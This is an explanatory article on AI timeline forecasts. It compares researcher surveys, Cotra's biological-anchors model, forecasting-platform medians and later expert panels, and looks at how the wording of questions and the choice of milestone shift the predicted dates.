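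### Surveys of AI researchers

In the largest surveys, researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences answered questions about two milestones. The first is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is when machines can do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents were to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

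| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Every task (50%) | Every occupation (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out between the first two surveys, yet the median date for AI to do every task moved by only one year. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in the roughly fourteen months before the third survey, where the median was 13 years earlier. The median date for every occupation was 28 years later in the second survey than in the first, then 48 years earlier in the third.

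Because response rates were low, the respondents may have been mostly enthusiasts. Grace and colleagues found little sign of this, and only 7.6% of those who answered in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about when such machines would arrive. Most of the forecasts therefore came from people who had not thought a great deal about the question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, which is little preparation for judging trends across the whole field.

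### Every task or every job?

The gap of 69 to 104 years between the two milestones makes little sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks.

The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the difference in their answers must come from the questions. 80,000 Hours suggests that people may have imagined humans keeping a few jobs, such as priest, though the instructions should have ruled this out. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out that the groups answered different preliminary questions. Before giving a date for all occupations together, people in one group estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job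 they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all occupations.

Other features of the survey also moved the answers:

| What differed | Difference in median date |
|---|---|
| "Every occupation" instead of "every task" (2023) | 69 years |
| Giving the probability for a set year instead of the year for a set probability | 17 years |
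| Answering in 2022 instead of 2023 | 13 years |
| Having studied outside Asia instead of in Asia | about 11 years |

The last three rows are for the "every task" milestone. A year of news, including ChatGPT, changed the median less than changing the form of the question did, and much less than switching between two phrasings that should mean almost the same thing. So two forecasters whose dates are decades apart may agree about the evidence but have different milestones in mind.

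### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to calculate a date instead of asking people for one. She estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She needed three estimates:

1. How much computation would the training take with the methods of 2020? Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. That is a low anchor. A very high one is all the computation done by animals' brains over the course of evolution. Others lie between them, and she gave each a weight.
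2. How quickly would better algorithms reduce that amount?
3. How quickly would the amount that developers could afford grow, as chips got cheaper and budgets got bigger?

In a simplified version, suppose that training needs G times as much computation as anyone can afford today. If better algorithms halve the requirement every h years, and the affordable amount doubles every d years, the wait is

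log₂(G) / (1/h + 1/d) years

The forecast went wrong mainly in the second estimate, where Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years. The only study then available, by researchers at OpenAI, had found a halving every 16 months in image recognition, and she adjusted that to a slower pace. Epoch AI later estimated a halving about every eight months for language models. The table uses the formula with invented round numbers: a billionfold gap in 2020 and an affordable amount that doubles every two years.

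| Requirement halves every | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 33 years | 2053 |
| 16 months | 24 years | 2044 |
| 8 months | 15 years | 2035 |

One wrong number can move the predicted date by almost two decades, even if the rest of the model is right. Using the study's own figure would have removed only half of the error.

Some readers instead suspect that Cotra might have adjusted some other number if this one had led to a much earlier date, because a date around mid-century sounded respectable in 2020. That is hard to disprove, but she had only one study of algorithms to choose from. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040 and attributed the change mostly to further thought rather than new events.

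Epoch AI's Direct Approach has a similar structure, but estimates the computation from scaling laws instead of biology and uses newer data. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a median of 2036. Those settings extend past trends, and Epoch AI doesn't present the result as its staff's considered view.

### Forecasts since 2023

In 2023, the median forecast among users of the forecasting website Metaculus was that the first general AI would arrive in 2039. By 2025, the median was 2031. To count as general, the AI must pass a list of tests, one of which requires a robot to assemble a model car. Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, adapted that question. In their version, the AI must pass for human under determined questioning, against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. Their median forecast was 2043.

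The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates for a different milestone. It reports a poll of a standing panel, taken between 20 April and 11 May. The milestone is an AI on sale that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

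These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The experts put half of the remaining 80% before 2050, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance by then. They put three-quarters of that 80% before 2065, which implies about a 60% chance by then, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

The milestone also depends on what the panel will say, and questions like this are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers noticed that one question had asked people to predict other people's judgments, but the institute had not reported the answers that way.

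A group's median can also move because its membership changes, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, but in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. One of its milestones is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code.

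Different definitions can't explain every disagreement. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions in *The AI expectations gap*. By 2030, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. More than half of the staff and 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

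According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered in August. Only the adults could answer "don't know," and the analysis left out those who did. When pollsters repeated the question in September, the adults' figure rose from 39% to 44%.

The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do and on how unemployment would change if AI did more of their own work. They mainly disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Anthropic's staff may have expected faster progress because they see new models early, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. The survey can't separate these explanations.

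Anthropic put each person's answers into its economic model, which gave median US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. At those rates, output would double in about 13 years and 4.4 years, respectively. The staff's answers come close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, though he was describing world output.

### How accurate were forecasts for particular tasks?

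Few forecasts of general AI have reached their target dates, but many about single tasks have. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median answer was 60% by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the top quarter of experts answered 81% or more and the bottom quarter 30% or less.

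The poll closed in September 2025. A year later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. A 60% chance over 15 years, spread evenly, is about 6% a year, so the median expert would have thought such an early result very unlikely.

The researchers who answered in 2023 also predicted this too late. They did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem by itself within ten years, and they expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved one. AI reached the mathematical milestone in 2026, so the predicted 20-year gap was wrong, though the order may still prove right for some other kind of mathematics.

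Other forecasts were too early. In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022. In 2023, they still placed that in the future. Later surveys repeated 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, and by 2022 and 2023 researchers had moved 15 of them to later dates and three to earlier ones. So they now thought they had been too optimistic about most of these tasks, even though the date by which they expected AI to be able to do all tasks had moved closer.

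Forecasts that were too late are also easier to spot than ones that were too early. The surveys count a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chooses to. AI doing a task shows that it was feasible, but if nobody has built a laundry robot, the reason may be that nobody could or that nobody with enough money tried.

Some forecasts of the next step were mostly right. In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a LessWrong user guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. It appeared that year with 175 billion. The user also expected it to handle pictures, which it could not do.

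But recent forecasts have underestimated AI agents' progress even over short periods. In the spring 2026 poll, the median expert gave a 50% chance that some model would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Before the poll closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about three hours. If the 80% time horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's main measure, it passed eight hours around September.

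### Do people who expect a sudden arrival also expect it sooner?

A forecaster can expect either sudden or gradual progress, and can expect it soon or much later. Byrnes expects an abrupt change, but in 2025 he thought the method behind it was probably 5 to 25 years away. Christiano, who argued for gradual progress, now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

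Surveys of researchers also show expected dates changing while expected suddenness stayed the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of being able to do every task. Over that period, the median date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 14 years earlier. These are group medians, so the two beliefs could still be linked in individual researchers.

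People have one good reason to expect AI to become good at everything both suddenly and soon. If AI speeds up AI research, the last stretch of progress takes less time and therefore ends sooner. But someone who doubts this feedback can still expect an early arrival because AI is already improving quickly. It is also possible to believe in the feedback but think that AI capable of starting it is decades away.

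The choice of milestone can even reverse who seems to expect AI sooner. Suppose two people agree that AI will be able to do all cognitive work in 2040, but one thinks it will take ten years to get there from 20% and the other thinks it will take one. The first person, who expects gradual change, would predict that AI will reach 20% in 2030, while the second, who expects sudden change, would predict 2039.
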